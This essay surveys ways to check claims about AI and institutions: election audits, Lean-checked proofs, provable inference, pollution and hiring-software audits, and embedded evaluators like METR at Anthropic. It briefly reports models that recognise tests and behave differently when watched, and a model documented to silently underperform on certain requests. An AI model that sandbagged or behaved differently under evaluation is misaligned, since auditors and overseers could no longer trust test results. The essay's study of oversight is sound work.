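*On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) turns a similar idea into a rule for engineers. Under this rule, a voting system is software-independent if hidden bugs or tampering in its software can never change the outcome without leaving evidence that somebody could find. The software may still be wrong, but people can check the result without having to trust the software.

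Optical scanners meet this condition. The voter marks a paper ballot, a scanner counts it, and officials keep the paper. If the scanner miscounts, a hand count can reveal the error and establish the correct result. The Nedap machines did not meet the condition, because their software produced the only record of the votes.

Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Testers can cast known votes on a few machines on election day and check the totals, but Rivest explains that this is a poor substitute because malicious software might receive a signal that it is being tested and count correctly until the test is over. A paper record avoids this problem because the ballots show how people voted, however the software behaved. AI developers now have a similar problem with models that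 recognise tests.

Somebody still has to compare the paper ballots with the machine's result, and counting millions of them by hand is slow. A risk-limiting audit usually needs only a small random sample. Officials keep drawing ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won, and if they never get it, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the maximum chance that the audit stops before a full hand count when the reported winner actually lost.

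Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe a version simple enough to do with pencil and paper. Suppose the machines report that one candidate beat another by 60% to 40%, and the law sets a risk limit of 5%. The auditors proceed as follows:

1. Write down the number 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random from all those cast, read it and put it back.
3. If it is a vote for the reported winner, multiply the number by 1.2. If it is a vote for the loser, multiply by 0.8.
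4. Stop and confirm the result if the number reaches 20. Otherwise draw again, or give up on sampling and count every ballot.

Each multiplier is the probability of drawing a given vote if the reported result is right, divided by the probability if the candidates tied. A random ballot shows a vote for the winner with probability 0.6 if the report is right and 0.5 if there was a tie, so the multiplier is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. For a vote for the loser, it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

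The threshold of 20 is 1 divided by the risk limit of 0.05. If the candidates tied, each draw is equally likely to multiply the number by 1.2 or 0.8, so on average the number stays at 1. If more than one audit in twenty reached 20, those audits alone would raise the average above 1, which is impossible. The chance of wrongly confirming the reported winner is therefore at most 5% if the candidates tied, and smaller if the reported winner lost.

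If the first 17 ballots are all for the winner, the audit can stop there, because 1.2¹⁷ is about 22. A more typical sample has 90 votes for the winner and 60 for the loser, which gives

1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5

The audit takes about 150 ballots on average if the reported shares are right. If the sample splits evenly instead, the number falls to about 0.13 after 100 ballots, and the auditors should start to suspect the machines.

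This calculation does not use the size of the electorate. Lindeman and Stark estimate that about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots cast in California in 2008 would have been enough to confirm Barack Obama's victory there at a 10% risk limit. The margin matters much more. Confirming a result of 52% to 48% at a 5% risk limit takes roughly 3,800 ballots.

Other methods need fewer ballots but more data from the machines. If a scanner reports how it read each ballot, auditors can compare those readings with the paper. With a 60 to 40 result and a 10% limit, they then need to check only 24 ballots if they find no discrepancies, compared with about 120 for the simpler method. Stark (2022) adds that the simpler method can't handle some kinds of sampling that the law may require, such as drawing separate samples from different groups of ballots.

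All these audits rely on the paper ballots. If someone replaced the ballots overnight, the audit would confirm the wrong winner, which is why Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit without a trustworthy paper trail may be "mere theater". Guarding the ballot boxes takes patience and honesty rather than knowledge of computers. The statistics are harder. Most citizens can follow the multiplication, but some will not see why 20 is enough. A full hand count is slower, but anyone can understand it, so keeping that option is useful for people who don't accept the sample.

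### What a machine-checked proof shows

Mathematicians can now check AI-written proofs without trusting the AI. The most popular tool among them is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean checks that every step of a proof follows by fixed rules from what came before, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Lean does not check that the theorem is the one people meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A version written in Lean can look right but be false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

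That mistake would be discovered, since Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a programmer accidentally writes a theorem that applies only to numbers that are both even and odd. No such numbers exist, so Lean will accept a trivial proof of whatever the theorem says about them. The proof is valid but useless, and only someone who reads the statement will notice.

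This gap mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena, in around 38 of 290 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the claim itself. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who heard that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it had. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

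Even reading the statement of a theorem can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. To be sure what the theorem means, a reader has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that an AI wrote. When Xena's post appeared in November, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that the proof worked, since a serious mistake would probably have broken it.

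Some proofs are also too long to check on an ordinary computer. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines of Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom Anthropic asked to look at it, ran out of memory and could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself has also had bugs, including a recent one in the part that checks whether a proof is valid. A separately written checker can guard against such bugs because it is unlikely to have the same ones.

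In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the researcher Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but that this is still basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't consider himself to know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them. This fairly describes most people's position, but they now have to take much less on authority. Someone who believes a Lean-checked theorem has to trust the checker and the people who read the statement, but not OpenAI, its model or a referee who may not have read the whole proof carefully.

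For Fermat's Last Theorem, a non-specialist could almost do the remaining check, because a teenager can understand the statement and could learn to read the formal version in an afternoon. But just stating the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, in Lean currently takes over 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. Lean has reduced the work that needs a specialist, but a lot remains in cases like this.

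More people can now use proof checkers such as Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. But in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that rushing to formalise everything could do lasting damage. Definitions need particular care because a wrong one can change the meaning of every theorem that uses it, even though Lean still accepts the proofs.

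### Proving which model answered

A person who sends a question to an AI company can't tell which model answers it. The company, or a service that passes on the question, could secretly use a cheaper model, and an attacker could alter the answer on its way back. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can't check by running a large model themselves, because it needs too much computing power.

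Cryptography can let users check which model produced an answer. The company first publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that works like a fingerprint and that the company can't later match to a different model. It then sends each answer with a proof that the model with this fingerprint produced it. The user's software can verify the proof without repeating the calculation or seeing the model's internal settings, which the company wants to keep secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve that produces such proofs.

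Proving that an answer came from the claimed model still takes a lot of computation. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Anchuri and colleagues propose proofs that use sampling to reduce the computation. A company could also prove only some of its answers, if users choose which ones after receiving them. If the company used the wrong model for 5% of answers and users demanded proofs for 100 at random, it would escape detection less than 1% of the time.

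The proof shows where an answer came from, but not whether the answer is true or the model is safe. Rivest similarly pointed out that confirming a voting machine runs the certified software does not show that the software is free of errors. The fingerprint is more useful if outside testers publish the one for the model they examined. Users can then check that they are getting the model that passed the tests, rather than one the company changed later.

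In June 2026, the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Fable said the model would silently perform worse if a classifier detected that someone was using it to develop frontier language models. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses this case and concludes that companies should give guarantees about how a model runs as well as how they train it. A cryptographic proof could expose a secret switch to a weaker model, but not a model trained to do worse on certain requests, because the fingerprint would still match. Hidden instructions could also go undetected unless the proof covers everything the model received.

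### Which claims about AI can people check?

Recounts, Lean and provable inference all need a precisely stated result and a record that the system cannot change without detection. Some claims about AI systems meet both requirements.

| Claim | Is the result precise? | Is there an independent record? |
|---|---|---|
| The program found 90 of the hospital's last 100 tumours | Yes | Biopsies and later scans |
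| The office calculated this woman's benefit by the published rule | Yes | Her payslips |
| This theorem is true | Yes, if the formal statement is right | A proof that anyone with a large enough computer can check again |
| This model wrote that answer | Yes | A fingerprint published beforehand |
| The chatbot did not push its users towards one party | Only partly | Rarely, since nobody knows what they would otherwise have thought |
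| This system is safe | No | Only of what has happened so far |

A pathologist has to read the biopsies in the first row, but she doesn't need to know anything about AI. For the benefits office, auditors could pick decisions at random and redo them by hand. If all 300 decisions in a sample are correct, the auditors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the office's decisions are wrong. The sample size needed is almost the same whether the office makes ten thousand decisions a year or ten million.

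The chatbot in the fifth row resembles a case that Rivest sets aside. A voting machine might show one candidate's name slightly brighter than the others and so influence some voters. A recount can't detect this, because the paper record shows only the votes they cast. Similarly, a chatbot that subtly changes someone's opinions leaves no record of the opinions she would have had without it.

"This system is safe" is even harder to check, because it may mean that the system rarely gives dangerous advice, that criminals can't misuse it or that it won't resist its operators. People may also disagree about how much of each risk is acceptable. The claim also covers future situations, including some that nobody has thought of. Election auditors can check a result against ballots that have already been cast, but there is no comparable record of what an AI agent will do next year on a network it has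 never seen.

One can replace the claim that a system is safe with narrower claims that non-specialists can check, for instance that it caused no reported injuries in 10,000 uses, or that a separate switch cut its power within a second in every drill. These claims are useful, but someone must still decide whether together they show that the system is safe, and that takes specialist knowledge of how it could fail in ways they don't cover.

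AI developers could make more outputs checkable by having their systems return each answer with a proof that a machine can check, as Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*. This could work well when people can write down exactly what a good answer is. If an AI draws up a hospital's night rota, for example, a simple program can confirm that no nurse has two shifts at once and that every ward has enough staff. But if the hospital forgot to ask for a rest day after a run of night shifts, the proof can still be valid for a rota that leaves nurses exhausted.

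### Should the court's standard apply beyond elections?

The German court was interpreting a constitutional rule about elections, but some of its reasons apply to other uses of power. Its point about shared software also holds for welfare systems, where one mistake in the program can harm everyone it deals with. Governments also have an interest in both election results and welfare debts, since ministers want to win and a treasury gains when a program overstates what people owe. If every notice in Australia's Robodebt scheme had shown the income it assumed for each fortnight, many people could have compared it with their payslips and found the error without help.

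The best argument against a wider standard is that elections are special. The court described them as the first and most important link in the chain that gives officials their authority. Citizens who can be sure of elections can leave other checks to officials they can vote out. Otherwise, they have no peaceful way to remove officials who rely on bad specialists. This is a good reason to be strictest about elections, but voting is a very blunt way to correct a particular program. A woman with a false debt can't wait three years for an election in which most voters will be thinking about other issues.

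Another objection is that requiring such checks could mean giving up useful systems. Germany could give up voting computers and lose little more than some convenience, but a hospital that gave up every program its patients could not check might miss tumours it would otherwise have found. No change to the paperwork would make a neural network's reading of a scan as easy to follow as a pile of ballots. Germany's interior ministry made a related argument in the voting case, that letting anyone verify everything down to the technical details would be excessive. The court required only that citizens be able to check the essential steps, which they could do with a paper record, without looking at the software.

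The court's reasoning may therefore be more useful elsewhere than its exact rule. The court started from the citizen's ability to check and asked whether another important interest justified giving that up. A benefits agency would usually fail this test, because it can print its calculation at almost no cost. A hospital would often pass, since the patient's interest in an accurate diagnosis can outweigh her interest in checking the program herself. But the hospital could still keep the biopsy results and later scans, and publish how many tumours the program missed.

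## Independent audit

If a hospital publishes how many tumours its program missed last year, a patient can read the number, but she can't tell whether the hospital counted properly or whether the company tested the program on enough elderly people before selling it. Someone with the right training has to check on her behalf and report what they find. This is the purpose of an audit, in which an outsider examines an organisation's claims or conduct against a stated standard and reports to a third party.

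Audits are easy to confuse with capability tests, certification and inspections. A capability test measures what a system can do, such as how many tumours the program finds in 1,000 scans. It needs no standard or third party, and companies often run such tests themselves. An auditor might then check whether the company ran the test as described, and whether finding 90% of tumours meets the terms of the contract. Certification means formally declaring that a product or organisation meets a standard. It often follows an audit, but a buyer who sees only the certificate doesn't learn how narrowly the product passed. An inspection is a visit by an official with legal powers, such as a food inspector who can close a kitchen. Auditors usually have no such powers and depend on someone else to act on their reports.

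### What an audit needs

An audit can bring specialist knowledge to a forum, such as a court or a ministry, if the auditor has competence, access and independence, the findings are published, and a bad finding has consequences. Suppose the health ministry requires a yearly audit of the scan reader.

An auditor without technical expertise will check the wrong things. An accountant can confirm that the company has a test report for every version of the program, but she may not notice that some of the test scans were also in the training data, which would make the program look more accurate than it is. A machine learning specialist would think to look for this, but she couldn't find it without access to both sets of scans. She would have to rely on the company's summary, and her report would add little to it.

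An auditor who lacks independence may find a problem and leave it out of her report because she wants the company to hire her again. Even an honest report doesn't help the ministry or the patients if only the company sees it. According to Human Rights Watch, auditors of factories that supply global brands described requests to delete findings from their reports, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails instead.

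Finally, if the ministry reads that the program misses twice as many tumours in younger women and renews the contract anyway, the company learns that it can ignore audits. Governments can also fail to act fully on audits of their own work. In 2023, New York's State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, recommended changes to how New York City governs its use of AI. City & State (2026), a magazine about New York politics, reported that a follow-up review found the city had only partly carried them out. The Comptroller can publish criticism but can't make the city act on it.

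### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's high court ordered plants that were likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the results to the plant and the state's pollution board.

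The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But the board, the plants and the auditors all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all of them.

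Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the board to fix this. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

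- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and usually leave a small profit.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, at the same places and by the same methods, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
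- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old rules. The auditors of those plants did not know this could happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

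| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to re-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | about 85% | about 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | about 67% | about 62% | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors seem to have invented many of their figures. For airborne particles, they reported that 73% of plants had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit, whereas the auditors had reported 7% over it. Inventing a figure just under the limit made sense because it kept the plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously low.

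The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. In Gujarat, at least, changing the incentives made a large difference, although other researchers had argued before the experiment that auditors who are closely involved with a client can't be impartial, even if they try.

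The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Capping the most extreme readings, which the researchers thought were genuine, reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by a research network that runs such experiments, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollution, but nearly all of the improvement was in water. The change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

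The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because honest audits mainly led the dirtiest plants to clean up, and many of those stayed over the limit. This fits how the board used its powers. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

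The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money, or return some of it to the plant, and go on inventing figures. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for that change. But this comparison was not randomised, and something else might have changed at the same time.

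The researchers roughly estimated the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. J-PAL explains that software now matches auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor officials can choose the pairings.

### Would this work for AI?

Companies that must have their AI audited usually choose and pay the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. The EU's Digital Services Act has the same weakness, because it requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit but lets them pick the auditor. It forbids fees that depend on the result and limits how many years in a row a firm can audit the same platform. Gujarat's old system also limited consecutive years, used qualified auditors and had penalties that were severe on paper, but its reports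 were still largely worthless. Rules like these are therefore weak evidence that an auditor is independent.

For some claims about AI, a regulator could copy the Gujarat system almost unchanged. A health ministry could charge makers of scan-reading software a fee, use the money to pay randomly assigned auditors, and have a university hospital repeat a fifth of the auditors' tests. This would work because two teams can use the same method to measure the share of tumours a program finds.

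Re-checking audits would work less well for a claim such as "the company took reasonable care to prevent misuse". Two good auditors may honestly disagree about this, so a difference between the auditor and the re-checker wouldn't show that either had been careless or dishonest. Paying auditors to agree with the re-checker could make things worse, because they would start guessing what the re-checker was likely to say.

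Auditors of advanced models also face the problem that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Re-checks only partly solved a similar problem in Gujarat, where plants knew in advance when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. A surprise visit by the re-checkers could catch this, but surprise doesn't help with an AI model that recognises the test itself.

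There may also be too few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three firms can audit an advanced AI model, and all three hope to sell other services to the company that makes it, choosing among them at random achieves little. Auditors also need time to learn how a complicated system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this takes a lot of work, as it does for a company's financial accounts, regulators could assign auditors for longer than a year.

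### Who pays in other industries

There is similar evidence from outside Gujarat, on problems other than pollution. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of whether almost 6,000 suppliers around the world followed the codes of conduct that they had agreed to. They found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, when the audit team had visited the supplier before, and when its members had less experience or training.

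These were ordinary audits rather than an experiment, so the factories that paid for their own audits may simply have been better run. The experiment in Gujarat did not have this weakness, and its results support the same conclusion. The result for training also suggests that independence is not enough, since whoever pays, an auditor who doesn't know what to look for will find fewer problems.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of whether this affects the agencies' judgement. Griffin and Tang compared how two teams inside one agency judged the same bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business of issuing them, and the gap between their judgements predicted which ratings the agency would later lower.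 Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

Rating agencies and large accounting firms also have reputations to protect, which gives them some reason to be honest. Even in Gujarat, there was some evidence that auditors known to be accurate could charge more. But a reputation for accuracy helps an auditor only with clients who want accuracy, and a company with something to hide will pay more for an auditor known to be lenient.

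### New York's law on hiring software

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers who use such software must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell applicants that they use the software.

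The auditor compares how the software treats people of different sexes and races. Suppose it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is then their selection rate divided by that of the most successful group:

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't set a minimum.

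In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* adds that only 267 of the employers had open jobs covered by the city's law at the time, but the share with an audit report was still about 5%.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. Two companies could use the same program and only one might need an audit. Each employer decides whether the law applies to it. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the company uses no such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply or is ignoring it. *Null Compliance* takes its title from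 this situation.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 per day, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit might help someone win one. This may be partly why the published results look so good. In the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Gujarat may have had a similar problem. About three in ten plants in the experiment filed no audit in a given year, and there were signs that the dirtiest plants were among them.

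The audits that employers did publish had problems too. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of them for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and leaving these applicants out of an audit can hide a bias. Suppose a program selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the selection rate for women is 0.9 times the rate for men. Another 100 applicants don't give their sex. If all of these are women and the program selects only 20, the true rate for women is 65 out of 200, and the ratio is 0.65. That is an extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a breach of the four-fifths rule.

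Some audits also used test data instead of real applicants' records. Auditors often had little choice, because most employers rent their software, and usually neither the employer nor the auditor can see the vendor's training data or how the program works. Some employers or auditors posted each new report at the same web address as the old one, which made it hard to see whether a program had improved.

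The State Comptroller reviewed how the city enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The responsible city department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped.

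The department mostly waited for complaints, but people had trouble making them. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that sells such audits. They report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

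The department may become stricter. It has more money, more staff and a new commissioner who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement in general. But stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 will achieve little while employers can decide for themselves whether it applies. The city could require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no software covered by the law, and publish all the filings in one register. Outsiders could then distinguish employers that have nothing to audit from those that have not filed, and officials could punish false statements.

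### Comfort and paperwork

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often produce comfort and paperwork instead of control. The quality of a school or a hospital is hard to measure, so auditors tend to check whether the organisation has systems for managing quality. The organisation responds by producing the records that auditors want. It may set up an office to do this while everyone else works as before, or it may start to neglect good work that is hard to document. In either case, the public is reassured without much reason.

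An AI company with dangerous models could likewise pass an audit of its safety policy and committee minutes. Such an audit may be worse than none if it leads a minister to stop asking questions.

Gujarat's old system fits Power's description well. Plants bought reports, auditors made up readings and the board filed the results, although none of them believed the figures. Plant owners asked the high court to abolish the audits because the board wasn't following them up. Yet the same kind of audit, often by the same firms, became far more honest under different rules, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. So an audit can be empty because of bad incentives, which a regulator can change.

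But the Gujarat auditors measured pollution, and the re-checkers could measure it again. If the auditors had only checked whether each plant had a pollution policy, accurate reports might have changed nothing. Power's criticism therefore still applies to AI audits that look mainly at a company's procedures. Auditors should examine results wherever they can, for example by repeating a sample of the company's safety tests or comparing its incident reports with its internal records. Where they can check only procedures, they should say so, so that nobody takes good paperwork as proof that a system is safe.

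### Who audits the auditors?

If people can't trust a company without an auditor, it seems they can't trust the auditor without a second auditor, or the second without a third. This could go on forever, so one might conclude that audits only move the problem somewhere else.

Random re-checks limit the problem because the re-checker doesn't have to repeat all of the auditor's work. Suppose an auditor can earn an extra 10,000 rupees by falsifying a report, and re-checkers catch one false report in five. If an auditor who is caught loses the extra money and also pays a penalty *P*, the average gain from a false report is

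0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × *P*

This is negative once the penalty is more than 40,000 rupees, so an auditor who cares only about money will do better by being honest. Losing a licence would usually cost much more than that. Repeated cheating is also hard to hide. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year. If a team with 15 plants falsified every report and re-checkers visited a random fifth of plants, its chance of escaping detection would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%.

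The re-checkers must have no stake in the result. The colleges in Gujarat were licensed auditors, but only for a different class of plants, so none of the plants they visited could hire them. They might still have taken bribes, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers and auditors could start to collude over a longer period. A regulator can make this harder by choosing the re-checkers at random too. It can also test them with cases to which it already knows the answer. The economist David Rahman has proposed a contract in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could give an auditor of AI systems a model with a planted fault. If the auditor missed it, even a minister with no technical training could understand what that meant.

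Publishing audits lets other people check them without permission. The 32 companies in New York came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled from public reports. Because the reports were public, the Comptroller could check the department's work as well as the employers'.

Re-checking an audit of a hiring program mostly takes patience and some statistics. Re-checking an audit of one of the most advanced AI models also requires access to the model and often to the company's internal records. METR and other outside evaluators now have such access at some AI companies, but the companies granted it voluntarily.

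## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company should always have embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access close to that of its staff. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* urged companies to slow the improvement of their models. He wanted the evaluators because outsiders can't see how good a company's unreleased models are, so a company could promise to slow down and then carry on as before. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

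Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* adds that evaluators at Anthropic would have the right to publish their findings. Before a report came out, Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Amodei compared this with banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank alongside its employees. The comparison fits the daily work, since someone who is there all year will notice things that a visitor reviewing documents would miss. It fits badly once the evaluator finds something wrong, because an AI company chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can fine it or order it to change.

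Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon pledged to match Anthropic's promise, and within a week Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also called for embedded evaluators. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without giving any outsider the access an employee has. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House preferred the industry to police itself, which left the companies largely free to set the terms.

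### METR's access at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that it can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

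The terms had been much tighter six weeks earlier, when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, including benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It had ten working days to test the model directly. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

### The November assessment

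On 5 November METR published its first big report from inside Anthropic, on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The work had begun in August, before Anthropic announced the new access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, and drew on some fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

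*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and had no chance to. It learned about them from the company's records and the people who built them.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

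Specialists were useful here partly because some of the evidence was easy to misread. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Suppose a project involves five weeks of writing code and then five weeks of waiting for a training run to finish. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the project still takes about 5.4 weeks instead of ten, which is less than twice as fast.

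Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence was redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

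Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research could help a rival do the same, and Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a given redaction served.

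An evaluator with inside access can sometimes check a company's reasons for redacting a report. When Anthropic published an earlier report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, METR (2026) reviewed all five redactions. Anthropic had made four of them to protect intellectual property. METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. For the November assessment, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

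The redactions matter more because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

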